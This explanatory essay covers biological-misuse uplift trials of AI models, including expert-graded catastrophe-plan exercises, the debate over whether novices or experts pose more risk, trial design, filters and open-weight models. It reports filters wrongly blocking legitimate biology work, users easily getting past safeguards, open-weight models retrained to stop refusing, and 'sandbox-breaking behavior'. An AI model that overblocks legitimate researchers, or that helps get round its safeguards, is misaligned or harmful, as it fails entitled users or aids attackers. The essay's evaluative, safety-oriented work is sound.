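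In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophe. The exercise had no internet-only group, so Anthropic relied on outside experts to judge how much the model had helped. The experts rated no plan as both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model also elaborated on ideas that could not work, and its output did not include a warning about this.

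By November the reported benefits were larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated that reproducing participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said so.

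Participants can misjudge how much time a model saves them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. The graders' estimate is better evidence, but it is still a guess about what a control group would have done. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Time saved on an unworkable plan is a poor measure of danger, although it is a reasonable measure of how much reading and analysis the model can do.

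Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model can help people with basic training work on known weapons but can't replace the rare, world-class experts that a team would need for new ones. In August Anthropic had written that the related Fable 5 could give a malicious person abilities they could find nowhere else. That claim goes further than Anthropic's published trials show, because they measured written plans that no one tried to carry out.

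### Novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about which group deserves more attention. The argument for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they had the means. The United States would then have about 300 such people in the general population, but only 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. Each expert would need 1,500 times a novice's chance of success for the two groups to pose the same danger.

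That is less unlikely than it sounds, because if a novice had a one in 100,000 chance of success, an expert would need only a 1.5% chance. The assumption that experts and novices are equally likely to want mass murder is also doubtful, and trained people have been behind some of the best-known biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry. The anthrax letters of 2001 were probably the work of a senior American biodefence researcher.

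A second reason to study experts is that they should benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If so, by the time a trial shows novices succeeding, experts will have been getting useful help for some time, and a government that waits for the novice result will act late.

The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, several experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this could be an illusion, since people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

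Many people also fall between the two groups. Half the Active Site participants studied a biological subject, though none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells, but the participants' experience varied little.

No published trial has tested whether models help experts in a laboratory. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and they differ so much in skill that two randomly chosen groups might not be comparable. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as success on work that nobody has done before.

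Another researcher from the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), wants researchers to start developing such trials now and to run large ones about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was under way. He thinks the shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

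### Skill, safeguards and open-weight models

How dangerous a model is in practice depends on more than its ability. Someone with a perfect written plan would still have to do the practical work, which Anthropic notes is difficult even for experts in the procedure it tested. The Active Site trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't ask anyone for help, whereas a determined person could practise for years or recruit someone with experience.

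Safeguards affect how much of a model's ability a malicious user can use. In 2025, nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. Developers have since added stronger filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and has the less capable Opus 5 answer instead.

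Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Vetted organisations can use Mythos for biomedical research, while everyone else gets Fable with its filters. So two products with equal ability can differ greatly in how much they help an attacker, even if both can search the web. The claim that misuse depends on ability holds best when users can remove or avoid a model's safeguards.

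Filters sometimes block legitimate users, because the same question can come from someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 and is equally well protected. Improvements like this take months, which is why METR's author wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. A company can tighten the filters on a model it runs itself if a later trial gives an alarming result.

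It can't do that with an open-weight model, which users can also retrain to stop refusing. AISI found in its cyber tests that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. If the same is true in biology, anyone can now download a model more capable than those the Active Site participants used in the summer of 2025.
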